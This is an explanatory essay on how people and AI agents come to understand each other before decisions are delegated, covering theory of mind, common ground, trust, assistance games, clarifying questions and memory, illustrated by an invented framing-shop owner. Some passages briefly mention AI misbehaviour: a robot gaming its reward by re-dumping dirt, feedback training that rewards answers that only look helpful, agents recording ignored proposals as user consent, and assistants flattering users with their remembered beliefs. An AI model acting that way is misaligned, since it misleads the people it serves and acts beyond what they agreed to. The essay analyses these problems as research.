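# Mutual understanding between people and AI systems before decisions or communication are delegated

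## What it means for a person and an AI system to know each other

Delegation to an AI system means giving it authority to act or decide for a person, rather than asking it for advice. That person is the principal, and an AI agent is a system that uses tools or accounts to reach a goal set by its principal. AI agents now send mail, make purchases and negotiate. Several fields have separately studied how much an agent and its principal need to know about each other: the psychology of conversation, management research on trust at work, the design of computer assistants, and a branch of philosophy in which philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for these relationships.

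An invented case shows the difference between advice and delegation. Ruth runs a picture-framing shop. For a year she has asked an AI assistant for advice, such as whether an insurance quote is reasonable or how to word a reply to a customer whose frame arrived cracked, and then decided for herself what to do. In January she starts delegating. She connects the assistant to her mailbox and the shop's bank card and writes, "Renew the contracts as they come up and answer the routine mail." *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) describes people in Ruth's position as willingly ceding some of their decision-making power to technology.

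Ruth can reject bad advice before it costs her money, but a bad renewal reaches the supplier before she sees it, and she may learn of it from her bank statement. Her short instruction leaves a lot unspecified, and the assistant fills the gaps with whatever information it has about her. Ruth connected the mailbox because of what she expects the assistant to do. Spending caps and cancellation rights might make up for some of what she and the assistant don't know about each other, but we first need to describe what they don't know.

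### Mutual theory of mind

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to guess what others think, want and intend from what they say and do. *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2024) applies the idea to a person and an AI system together. Each party forms an interpretation of the other and gives feedback, in words or behaviour, that depends on it. Each then uses the other's feedback as evidence, so the two interpretations shape each other, and an error in one can cause an error in the other. If a user thinks the assistant can only handle simple commands, she will write simple commands, and the assistant will base its interpretation of her on those.

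Wang and Goel divide the process into construction, recognition and revision. In the construction stage, the assistant goes through a year of Ruth's mail and infers, for example, that she prefers continuity to haggling. Its user model is what it holds or infers about her wants, knowledge and circumstances. In the recognition stage, it drafts a renewal for the card terminal "on the same terms as last year", and Ruth sees from the draft what sort of customer the assistant takes her to be. This changes her mental model of the assistant, meaning her beliefs about what it can do, what it will do and why. Revision begins when she replies, "Not that one, they've put their fees up." The assistant updates its user model, and Wang and Goel add that it should then tell her about the update. Ruth's remark could be a fact about one company or a rule about price rises in general, and unless the assistant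 tells her which it has stored, she won't find out until the next renewal.

The interpretations can also nest. Ruth has beliefs about what the assistant knows about her, and the assistant makes inferences about what she believes about it. These outer layers cause ordinary problems. Ruth had a furious phone call with the terminal company in December, and she half assumes that the assistant knows about it, because it seems to know everything else. It has no access to her calls. As long as its user model contains nothing about what Ruth thinks it knows, nothing prompts it to tell her that it doesn't know about the call, so she has no reason to mention it.

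Some evidence suggests that software can track what people think of it. Wang and Goel ran a virtual teaching assistant on a class forum with about 376 students for ten weeks, and found that the wording of the students' questions helped to predict how humanlike, intelligent and likeable the class judged it to be. This is much less specific than knowing what Ruth expects to happen with her bank card. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) came closer. Participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as diamonds in one and ovals in the other, by placing one card at a time. One version of the learner continually estimated what the teacher thought it had understood. When that estimate differed from what it had actually worked out, it told the teacher which feature it thought they were teaching and which alternative it had not yet ruled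 out.

The 30 people in the analysis placed more informative cards after these two-part remarks than after the remarks of two simpler learners, and they rated the feedback as more useful. But they were not measurably more confident that the learner had understood them, and many could not tell the learners apart. A card game is a narrow test, but the result casts doubt on whether people can judge by feel that an assistant has the right idea.

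Revision also depends on people objecting when the picture of them is wrong, which they do not always do. In interviews with 20 students and a survey experiment with 198, Wang and Goel presented personality profiles they had written themselves, some deliberately false, as the work of an AI system. Some of the interviewed students found a little truth in the false profile, while others blamed themselves for the mismatch.

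### Common ground

Even if a person and an AI system each have a good picture of the other, those pictures leave out what the two have established together. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people hold mutually, and "grounding" for the work of adding to it. On their account, a speaker gets something across only when the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In their example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and he has succeeded in asking his question only when she says "no".

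The evidence can be a nod or an "uh huh", a fitting next remark, or simply unbroken attention, but people look for some positive sign, not just the absence of complaint. The speaker and listener stop looking when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion rises with the stakes. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of Don, who will want stronger evidence that Michael has understood him if he really hates being stood up in public places. A loose grasp of "routine mail" was good enough while Ruth only wanted advice, but it is no longer enough once the assistant starts sending the replies.

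*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites telephone experiments from the 1960s in which pairs of people described unfamiliar patterns to each other, settled on shared labels and needed fewer words as they went on. Ruth will gradually start writing "the usual" in the same way, which is safe only if she and the AI system have actually agreed on what it means.

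*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which language models tended to presume common ground rather than establish it, and the dialogue they wrote was 77.5% less likely than human conversation to include grounding acts. Those models are now old, but a similar problem has appeared in the memories that newer assistants keep. Suppose the assistant had offered in November to renew anything under £500 without asking, and Ruth, who was busy, had ignored the offer and asked about glass prices.

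*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 160 test scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. In matched versions of the history, the user either accepts the proposal or moves on. Weeks later, the event covered by the arrangement occurs. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts where the user had accepted and asks where the user had not, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. Across four language models and four memory systems, no combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. Agents given the full conversation history got between 3% and 14% right. Yet two of the same memory systems scored 75% on existing tests of how well they track a user's changing facts and preferences.

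One reason is that two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored between 86% and 100% of the ignored proposals that remained in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. Such an agent would record in Ruth's file that she wants small renewals done without asking her.

The test used lighter, cheaper models, and stronger ones may do better. The defect also looks reducible. Chen and colleagues added a ledger of who proposed what and whether the user accepted it, with a check against it before consequential actions. This raised one model with the full history from 13% to 49% of pairs correct, though it still got about half wrong.

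In Clark and Brennan's account, "acceptance" is evidence of understanding, which leaves open whether the person agrees. That matters a good deal once an assistant can spend money. Ruth understood the £500 offer but never agreed to it. Understanding is enough for advice, but delegation also requires her agreement, which is seldom plain in real conversations. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41.3% of the assistants' proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24.3%.

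### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that it will do something important to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) classes reliance, the act of depending on a system, as behaviour: a physician who accepts a medical system's predictions relies on the system, but may have little or no trust in it. Similarly, Ruth might leave the mailbox connected only because she is too busy with Christmas orders to deal with mail.

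Trustworthiness is whatever about the assistant would make trust in it well placed. Calibrated trust matches how dependable the assistant is on a particular task. The definition must include the task because an assistant may write faultless replies to customers but miss every notice period in a contract, so a single level of trust would be wrong for one of the two tasks.

A match can also come about by luck. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) uses the philosopher Carolyn McLeod's distinction between well-grounded trust, the philosophers' term for calibrated trust, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. If Ruth's first six renewals all came up on unchanged terms, she may be right to trust the assistant with a price rise, but those renewals are no evidence that it can handle one. Being able to predict someone is also different from trusting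 them. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always "shoots the messenger." He is predictable, which is why nobody wants to bring him bad news.

They trace trustworthiness to ability (competence in a specific domain), benevolence (how far the trusted party wants to do good to the one who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable). In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See wrote about trust in automation using terms that suit a machine better: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). The two lists roughly correspond, and each gives Ruth something to find out.

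| Mayer and colleagues, on people | Lee and See, on automation | What Ruth would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Does it read renewal terms correctly, notice periods included? How often has she had to correct its replies? |
| Integrity | Process | Does it ask before going beyond what she allowed? Does it tell suppliers the truth? What does it check before it renews? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Did its makers design it to get a small shop good terms, or to keep subscriptions running? |

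Ruth can answer the question in the top row by keeping a tally. The question in the bottom row is harder, and the parallel is weakest there, because benevolence is an attitude of the trusted party, while purpose is what the people who made the system intended. Two old disputes arise from this difference.

### Does a system that predicts a person know her?

One side points out that people can't see directly into each other's minds either. Ruth's sister has watched her for forty years and makes good guesses. Wang and Goel describe human theory of mind similarly, as conjecture from verbal and behavioural cues. If a machine guessed as well across as wide a range of situations, it would be hard to name what the sister has and the machine lacks, at least for running a shop. The learner in the card experiment had only probabilities over a few models of how teachers reason, which nobody would call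 insight into people, but it still elicited better teaching.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI systems build statistical models of human behaviour without any genuine understanding of mental states, and that pretending otherwise may hinder collaboration. A contract renewal shows why the difference matters. Suppose Ruth has renewed with the same glass supplier six years running, which suggests she will do so again. But she renewed because the owner gave her credit in her first bad winter, and he is selling the business in March. Anyone who knew this would treat the next renewal as an open question. A model fitted only to the past renewals would give a seventh its highest probability yet, just when that prediction was most likely to be wrong.

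A defender of prediction can fairly reply that the reason is just more data, and that a system with access to the old letters would predict the change too. The dispute then narrows to how well a system's predictions hold up when circumstances change, which researchers can test. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* favours studies of how a system changes people's behaviour in shared work over more scores on theory-of-mind tests.

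However, being able to predict a person's decision does not give an assistant the authority to make it. Even if the assistant could predict perfectly that Ruth would say yes, she would still not have said it. Chen and colleagues point out, for example, that a person's dislike of cold sales pitches does not authorise an assistant to reject them.

### Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

The philosopher Annette Baier, whom *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes, held that to trust someone is to rely on their good will, "as distinct from their dependable habits". Karen Jones, in a passage that *Data over dialogue* (2025) reproduces, adds that we expect the person we trust to be moved by the very thought that we are counting on them. Machines seem to fail both conditions. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and *The State of AI Ethics Report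 (Volume 5)* (2021) recounts his example. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he fears social sanction. Ryan thinks the women merely rely on him, because trust depends on motives and not only on past behaviour.

The difference between habit and good will matters in practice because a habit covers cases like the ones that formed it, while good will, where it exists, extends to cases nobody foresaw. Ruth has decent grounds for expecting the fortieth reply about opening hours to resemble the first thirty-nine, but much weaker grounds for predicting how the system would handle a letter from a customer's solicitor.

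*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers the user's side. A person relies on a stool to hold their weight, but would not feel betrayed if it broke. People do ascribe intent to AI systems, so the paper uses "trust" rather than "reliance" for them. It calls that trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness, measured against a specific contract, causes it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also defends a broader sense of "trust", partly because people already use the word that way and partly because it seems apt in some cases.

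The appeal to what people feel is the weaker of these replies. It shows that people treat machines as having intentions, which Ryan can accept, and *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* itself accepts that the machine has no real intent. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) raises the concern that calling AI trustworthy reinforces the habit of seeing it as human. That habit may also depend more on the user than on the machine. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues had language models play users with different personalities and counted the messages in which those users treated an assistant as having a mind. Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised the share of such messages by 13.4 percentage points, while making the assistant warmer or more flattering barely changed it. The users were simulated, and the results varied considerably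 with the model that played them, so the finding is only a hypothesis about people. If it holds, a person's feeling that their assistant means well is poor evidence that it does.

A better reply is that training can give a system a general disposition to further its user's interests, and that this disposition might cover as many situations as good will does. That may be true, but Ruth could not tell from a run of ordinary renewals. Ryan's objection does not refute the psychologists' definition of trust, because a person can be willing to depend on something that has no good will. But it does change the evidence that would justify trust to the system's record on similar tasks and the intentions of the people who built and run it.

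### Who can see what

Two people usually get to know each other over time. If a bookkeeper had spent a year handling Ruth's correspondence, Ruth would have learned a good deal about him too. The assistant can hold years of her mail and search it in seconds, while Ruth sees its drafts, some settings and perhaps a page of stored memories. That page might wrongly list the £500 rule as her own wish, and she can delete the entry only if she sees it.

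The experiment by Yan and colleagues reproduces the imbalance on a small scale. Some of their assistants received five facts about the user, supposedly left over from earlier sessions. Some were also instructed to go along with the user and not to point them towards other people or professional support. The simulated user saw only the conversation and wasn't told that the assistant had these facts.

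In that experiment, the researchers had the role that a provider, the company that runs the assistant, ordinarily has. The provider can write standing instructions that Ruth never reads, decide what the memory keeps, and replace the underlying model overnight, after which the mental model she spent months building may no longer fit. Wang and Goel describe mutual theory of mind as having two parties, but Ruth's arrangement also includes the provider, which has the most control over how the assistant behaves and which she hears from least.

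Cila argues that people should be able to see an agent's intentions and protocols before they commit to working with it. She borrows the question of what a voice assistant in a shared household should do when a mother-in-law asks where her daughter-in-law is. It could tell her, stall or refuse. Ruth's assistant will face similar questions when it handles her email. The glass supplier might send a friendly message asking whether she has been getting other quotes. That is routine mail, and the assistant might answer truthfully, put him off or pass the message to her. The provider may already have decided which it will do, and Ruth would do well to find out before she connects the mailbox.

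## How an AI system learns what a person wants

Ruth gave the assistant one sentence about renewals and routine mail. To fill in the rest, it can ask her questions, show her examples, explain what the options mean, study her past actions or check what it has already stored about her. Each method can miss something. A question doesn't help if Ruth has never thought about the matter, and her old contracts show what she signed but not what she would have preferred. The assistant also has to judge when it knows enough to act, because every question takes some of the time Ruth hoped to save.

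### Instructions

When a person tells an AI system "Renew the contracts as they come up", the system learns what the person wants and also has permission to do it. It would not have that permission if it had only predicted what the person wanted. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that adapt to individual users, calls such statements explicit preferences. An assistant can use them without guessing, but people state few of them.

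Ruth's instruction leaves out the price, the length of the new term and what counts as a contract, and a longer instruction would only cover the cases she thought of. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Similarly, an assistant that renewed everything at any price would have done exactly what Ruth wrote.

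In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite precise software tasks as vague requests, then tested how well agents could find the parts of the code that needed changing. On a measure that penalises both missed parts and wrong guesses, an agent trained to work alone from the vague request scored 44.1 out of 100, while one trained to ask questions scored 64.5. The simulated user who answered the questions could see the precise version of the task, so the missing information was always available to an agent that asked.

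### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for an incentive that would lead an assistant to ask when it is unsure, rather than a rule telling it to. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which software watches someone act and works out which goal would make those actions sensible. Copying that goal would be a mistake, because a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, not start wanting it too. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but someone teaching a helper slows down, explains things and points out where the spare coffee is.

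Their alternative is a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The person knows what they want, written θ, and the system does not, though both know the initial probability of each possible θ. At every step the person takes an action a<sub>H</sub>, the system takes an action a<sub>R</sub>, and both receive the same reward R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ), where s is the current state of the world. Both try to maximise the total reward over the whole game, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The system gains by observing and asking, because its reward depends on θ, which it cannot see. The person gains by teaching, because a better-informed system earns more for both of them. Both incentives come from the shared reward, so there is no need to add a separate bonus for questions or lessons.

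An example from the same paper, with numbers filled in, shows how teaching differs from ordinary behaviour. A person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.48, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. A robot that started out treating every θ as equally likely, and took this choice at face value, would infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

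So a good assistant should allow for the possibility that the person it works for is trying to teach it something. If Ruth rejects a £5 increase on a trade magazine, she might care about the £5, or she might be showing the assistant how she feels about price rises. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games without assuming the person is perfectly rational. In their solutions too, the person teaches and the robot treats her actions as teaching.

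Most chat assistants instead learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) object in *AssistanceZero* that people sometimes rate unhelpful answers highly, which rewards deception, and that rating one response at a time discourages clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the assistant receives no reward for an answer that only looks helpful.

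Solutions to assistance games have been hard to compute. Earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible structures, and the assistant had to work out which house its partner had in mind. A standard training method produced an assistant that built little or nothing, because early in training most of its blocks were wrong and lowered its score. An assistant that predicted its partner's actions and the likely rewards, and planned from those predictions, did better. This assistant cut a simulated builder's actions from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built walls too high and a player broke one of the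 blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

All this depends on the assistant sharing Ruth's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the system's lack of information, whereas human employees also have desires of their own. This argument leaves out the provider, which has its own commercial interests and decides what the assistant learns to pursue. In the game, Ruth also knows θ from the beginning, and θ never changes. But in practice she may have no opinion yet about half the terms in an insurance policy, and what she wants in January may change by March.

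### When to ask and when to act

Suppose the contract for the card terminal comes up for renewal at higher fees, and the assistant thinks it 70% likely that Ruth would want to renew anyway. If a wrong renewal means a loss of 10 units for her and the interruption of a question means a loss of 1, renewing without asking would lose her 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, so the assistant should ask. At 95% confidence, the average loss would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it should renew without asking. The break-even point is 90%. In general, a question that will settle the matter is worth asking when the chance of error times the loss from an error is greater than the loss from asking.

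Some answers leave the assistant unsure what the person wants. If Ruth is serving a customer and replies "whatever's easiest", the assistant might still have a 25% chance of being wrong. The expected loss from asking would then be 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, more than from acting straight away.

Whether the renewal can be reversed changes the result even more. If Ruth could cancel within a fortnight and lose 2, acting at 70% confidence would lose only 0.6 on average, so the assistant should renew and tell her. If the contract locked her in for three years and a mistake meant a loss of 100, the assistant should ask unless it was more than 99% sure. It therefore needs to read the cancellation terms before deciding whether to ask her.

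Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that calculates whether a clarifying question is worth asking. It lists a handful of things the user might mean and estimates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, revises its estimates after each one, and works out how good its best action would be. It asks only if the expected result, minus the user's effort in reading and answering, is better than acting now. If the user can correct it afterwards, the value of acting includes what it would learn from the correction.

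A common alternative is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty most and stop at some threshold. But a question can reduce uncertainty about things that don't matter. Asking Ruth which courier she prefers would teach the assistant something about her, but wouldn't help it decide about the card terminal.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After learning from some example users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about six points worse than the new method. In a separate question-answering test, only the new method asked fewer questions when users could correct the answer afterwards. Extra reasoning effort was no substitute for the method. Above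 a low setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra effort to polish its answer.

The users in these tests were language models, and the researchers set the penalty for asking a question. How much a question inconveniences Ruth depends on whether there is a queue in the shop. The calculation also relies on the assistant's confidence being accurate. If it is right only 70% of the time when it claims to be 95% confident, it will go ahead expecting an average loss of 0.5, when the actual average is 3.

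### Do assistants ask enough?

Some evidence suggests that models' uncertainty affects when they ask for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions to place pieces whose descriptions could be ambiguous. The more evenly a model's belief was spread over the possible pieces, the more often it asked. GPT-5 asked by far the most, and nearly all the models' questions named the piece causing the confusion.

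A model can ask more questions when it is less sure and still ask far too few. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone-operating agents incomplete requests and a history of the user. Some missing details are in the history, and only the user knows the others. By default, the best agent obtained 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply. Only 60% to 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. With a separate clarification step, the agents asked more questions and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary. Ruth might reasonably accept that trade-off for contracts but not for routine mail.

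Questions also differ in how much work they give the user. Sun and colleagues count a question as low effort if the user can answer from what they already had in mind, and as high effort if they have to look something up. Questions that the user thinks about but can't answer fall in between. "Would you renew if the fee went up by a tenth?" is a better question for Ruth than "What is your current transaction rate?", which she would have to look up. A session also counts as high effort if the agent asks nothing and gets the task wrong, because the user then has to find the mistake. By this standard, GPT-5 kept effort low in only 36.6% of sessions on the software task. Training that penalised troublesome questions raised a 36-billion-parameter model's share from 43.7% to 75.6%.

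Starting with broad questions can also help an AI system learn what a person wants. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users preferences that they would reveal only when asked. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and learned about the spicy food on its third question. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B asked about regional cooking, particular dishes and festivals first, and didn't learn this until its fifth.

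Success across the tests ranged from 32% to 98%. With three hidden preferences, the models still got around 90% of medical questions right, but only 20% to 50% of shopping questions. The models were small and are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current assistants. But the gap between topics suggests that an assistant that asks good questions in one area may not do so in another.

### Preferences the person has not formed yet

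Better questions only help if Ruth has an answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out that people often don't. Someone buying their first hiking boots can give a size and a budget, but has no view about tread depth if they don't know it matters.

COPREF models a user who is still forming preferences. It tracks which features the person has formed a preference about, a list that starts short and grows only when the assistant does something that helps the person form another. Its three kinds of feature come from a classification in information economics that describes what buyers need to know before they can judge a product.

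| Kind of feature | What helps the person form a preference | If Ruth were choosing shop insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question is enough | The most she can pay each month |
| Experience | Real examples to react to | How much paperwork she would tolerate in a claim |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether customers' pictures need cover while they are in her shop |

Saracay and colleagues tested the model by asking 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a question about one feature, such as the neckline or the material. They could answer it, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Nobody could answer every question straight away. Over the ten rounds, 44% of participants asked for both kinds of help, and the rest asked for only one. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in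 75% after getting an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

The study supports the claim that questions alone are not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the help produced good preferences. The researchers counted a preference as unlocked if the participant typed anything into the box, and nobody had to buy or wear the sweater. Participants also chose which kind of help they got, so the two percentages don't show that examples work better than explanations.

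Drafts can serve as examples when the task is writing. Ruth may find it hard to describe the tone she wants in a reply to a complaint about a cracked frame, but easy to say which of two drafts sounds like her. In one test, Tsaknakis and colleagues let the simulated user comment on a summary after each turn, instead of only answering questions, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%.

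If conversation helps to form a preference, though, the assistant may influence the preference it is supposed to discover. Showing Ruth an insurer's preferred examples could leave her wanting that insurer's policy. COPREF avoids this problem by giving every simulated user a target item from the start. The item's features determine the right preferences, and the conversation only makes the user aware of them. This keeps the scoring simple, but real shoppers may have no such target, and then it is unclear what θ the assistant should try to learn.

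### What happened when agents went shopping

Saracay and colleagues turned the model into a benchmark, COSHOP, covering clothes, films and books. Each domain has 100 simulated customers based on real people's records. The target is the last item the person bought or rated at least four out of five. A clothes customer starts aware of about 4 of 37 relevant features. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue on its own and recommends five items. The customer picks one, using only the preferences formed by that point, and the pair succeeds if that item is the target.

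Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received the full preferences at the start, but 27.6% after a conversation with customers who had to form theirs. No model scored above 56% with these customers in any of the three domains. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% in a version where a question could bring out any preference, and 27.7% with the three kinds of feature. So vague requests lowered scores a lot on their own, and the customers' lack of knowledge about halved the remaining score.

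How the models talked to customers explains much of this. They asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked customers to confirm things they had already made clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed customers items that did not exist in 47% of conversations. Sometimes a model found the right item but the customer did not recognise it. GPT-5.2 included the right item in its five recommendations for 65% of clothes customers, but only 56% chose it.

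The researchers partly remedied this simply by replacing the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones. The share of preferences that GPT-4.1-mini's customers developed rose from 44% to 61%, and the model's accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

The 27.6% does not measure how often a real shopper would be happy, since a shopper might be just as pleased with another of the catalogue's 37,570 garments. A language model played the customers, and the software that decided which features an agent had asked about was only 74% accurate, so some good questions may have received no credit. Some of the labels are also questionable. The benchmark derives the three kinds of feature from purchase statistics, so it treats a book's author as something that every customer needs explained before they can have a preference. The task is easier than real life because a single mention is enough to form a preference,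 and customers never forget or change their minds.

Stronger models did not always do better among the five tested. GPT-4.1-mini, which is older and smaller than GPT-5.2, beat it by 46% to 21% on films and by 20% to 6% on books. GPT-5.2 talked less and searched more, when it should have done the opposite because the customer was the one who lacked information. Models released since the test may well do better.

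*AcCoRD* (2026) found a similar weakness in shopping and travel planning, again with simulated users. Some of these users recognise a preference only when they see a relevant option, such as a traveller who remembers checked luggage on seeing a fare that includes it. Others want something unavailable and have to settle for an alternative. All five models did worst in these cases. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met every preference less than 30% of the time, and telling the models to think about what they didn't know made no real difference. An assistant working for Ruth would have to show her the renewal terms that might matter, including any she never mentioned.

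### Past behaviour

Past behaviour is attractive evidence because Ruth doesn't have to do anything extra to provide it. The assistant already has her old orders and can see how heavily she edits its drafts. Xu and colleagues distinguish historical data, which shows relatively stable traits, from interaction data, which shows what the person wants at the moment. If Ruth usually writes long, friendly emails but has sent three curt ones this morning, the assistant should probably keep today's drafts short.

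Ruth's order history can mislead an AI system because it includes her compromises. Last spring she ordered grey backing board because the supplier had run out of black. The history suggests that she likes grey. It doesn't show that she wanted black, and it leaves out better products she never came across.

Saracay and colleagues gave two of their models the customers' past purchases or ratings, and both scored lower with this history than without it in all three domains, though some of the differences were small. The history should have helped, because the benchmark had used the same records to decide which features each customer would find easy or hard. The two models are not the strongest, and others might make better use of the records, but an assistant's access to a large mailbox does not show that it has learned much from it.

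Behaviour may be a better guide to how someone likes to work. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users with different preferences, such as for pace and how often an agent should ask for confirmation. The users revealed these preferences only through their behaviour. Agents that took them into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience, though language models did the scoring, and their ratings agreed only moderately to fairly well with people's. An assistant should also be careful about what it concludes from behaviour. If Ruth approves twenty renewals without comment, she may find the requests annoying, or she may be glad to see them and have nothing to add.

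### What memory keeps and loses

Memory lets an assistant avoid asking a person the same question repeatedly. Typically, software picks out what seems worth keeping from a conversation and stores it, either as written notes or as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. When a new request arrives, the software looks up entries that seem relevant and adds them to what the model reads before it responds. Errors can occur at any of these steps. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested recorded proposals as users' own wishes even though the users had ignored them. A system can also distort what people did say.

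*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that interviews people and turns their answers into a short list of rules. In an excerpt from the user study, the agent asked one participant how they liked a drink with a meal, and the participant answered, "Cold, always." CLIPR turned this into "Always serve drinks cold", which no longer mentions meals. The participant also avoided caffeine after 2 pm, and the rule changed this to after lunch. When the participant wanted healthier snacks because they were on a diet, the rule kept the snack preference but left out the reason.

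CLIPR works well by the standards of the field. On three datasets of ambiguous requests, it chose the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 50%, 28% and 31% for the same models without information about preferences. Its errors are small, but larger errors of the same kind would cause Ruth trouble.

An assistant that stores an instruction without its context may apply it to tasks where it doesn't belong. Suppose Ruth, annoyed with a supplier over damaged goods, tells the assistant to keep its replies short and not to apologise. If it stores this as a general rule for her correspondence, a customer whose wedding photograph got scratched will receive a curt reply with no apology. Retrieving stored rules by similarity won't reliably prevent this, because both cases are complaints about damaged goods. Private facts can leak between tasks in the same way, which matters more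 once the assistant speaks to other people for her.

It is hard to tell when a rule no longer applies if it was stored without its reason. The participant's diet will end one day, but nothing in the stored rule would prompt a system to check. CLIPR accepts a change to its rules only if the new version does at least as well on the decisions it has recently processed. This stops one confusing remark from ruining rules that work, but it could also block a genuine change of mind, because the person made those earlier judgments under the old preference. Hyk and Saisubramanian acknowledge that they assume preferences stay stable and that they designed the updates to fix mistakes in the original interview. The note about Ruth's glass supplier would have to include her reason for staying, so that the assistant would ask again once the owner decided to sell.

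An assistant may also fail to use information it has stored. Tsaknakis and colleagues found that models' most frequent errors were neglecting a preference they had discovered earlier in the conversation, or applying it only in part.

An assistant may also use a person's remembered opinions to flatter them. Xu and colleagues include a person's "factual stances" among the preferences that a personalised agent can act on. It makes sense for an assistant to remember that Ruth dislikes plastic frames and to recommend wooden ones. But suppose she also believes that nobody under forty buys framed prints, and she asks whether to stop stocking them. Her belief should not affect what the assistant tells her about the market. A model trained on approval has some incentive to agree with her, and it can use her remembered opinions to predict what she would like to hear. The size of this effect would have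 to be measured, for instance by asking the assistant the same factual questions with and without her opinions in memory. In the meantime, an assistant could at least store what Ruth wants separately from what she believes.

### Inspecting and correcting the record

Ruth can only correct a record she can read, which favours written rules over embeddings, even where an embedding would capture more. Anyone who looked at CLIPR's list could see that "after lunch" was wrong and change it. Hyk and Saisubramanian also found that rules learned with one language model worked almost as well with others, so a readable record could still be used after a change of model or even of provider. The 30 participants in their study rated CLIPR as less effort than a system that learned from constant feedback.

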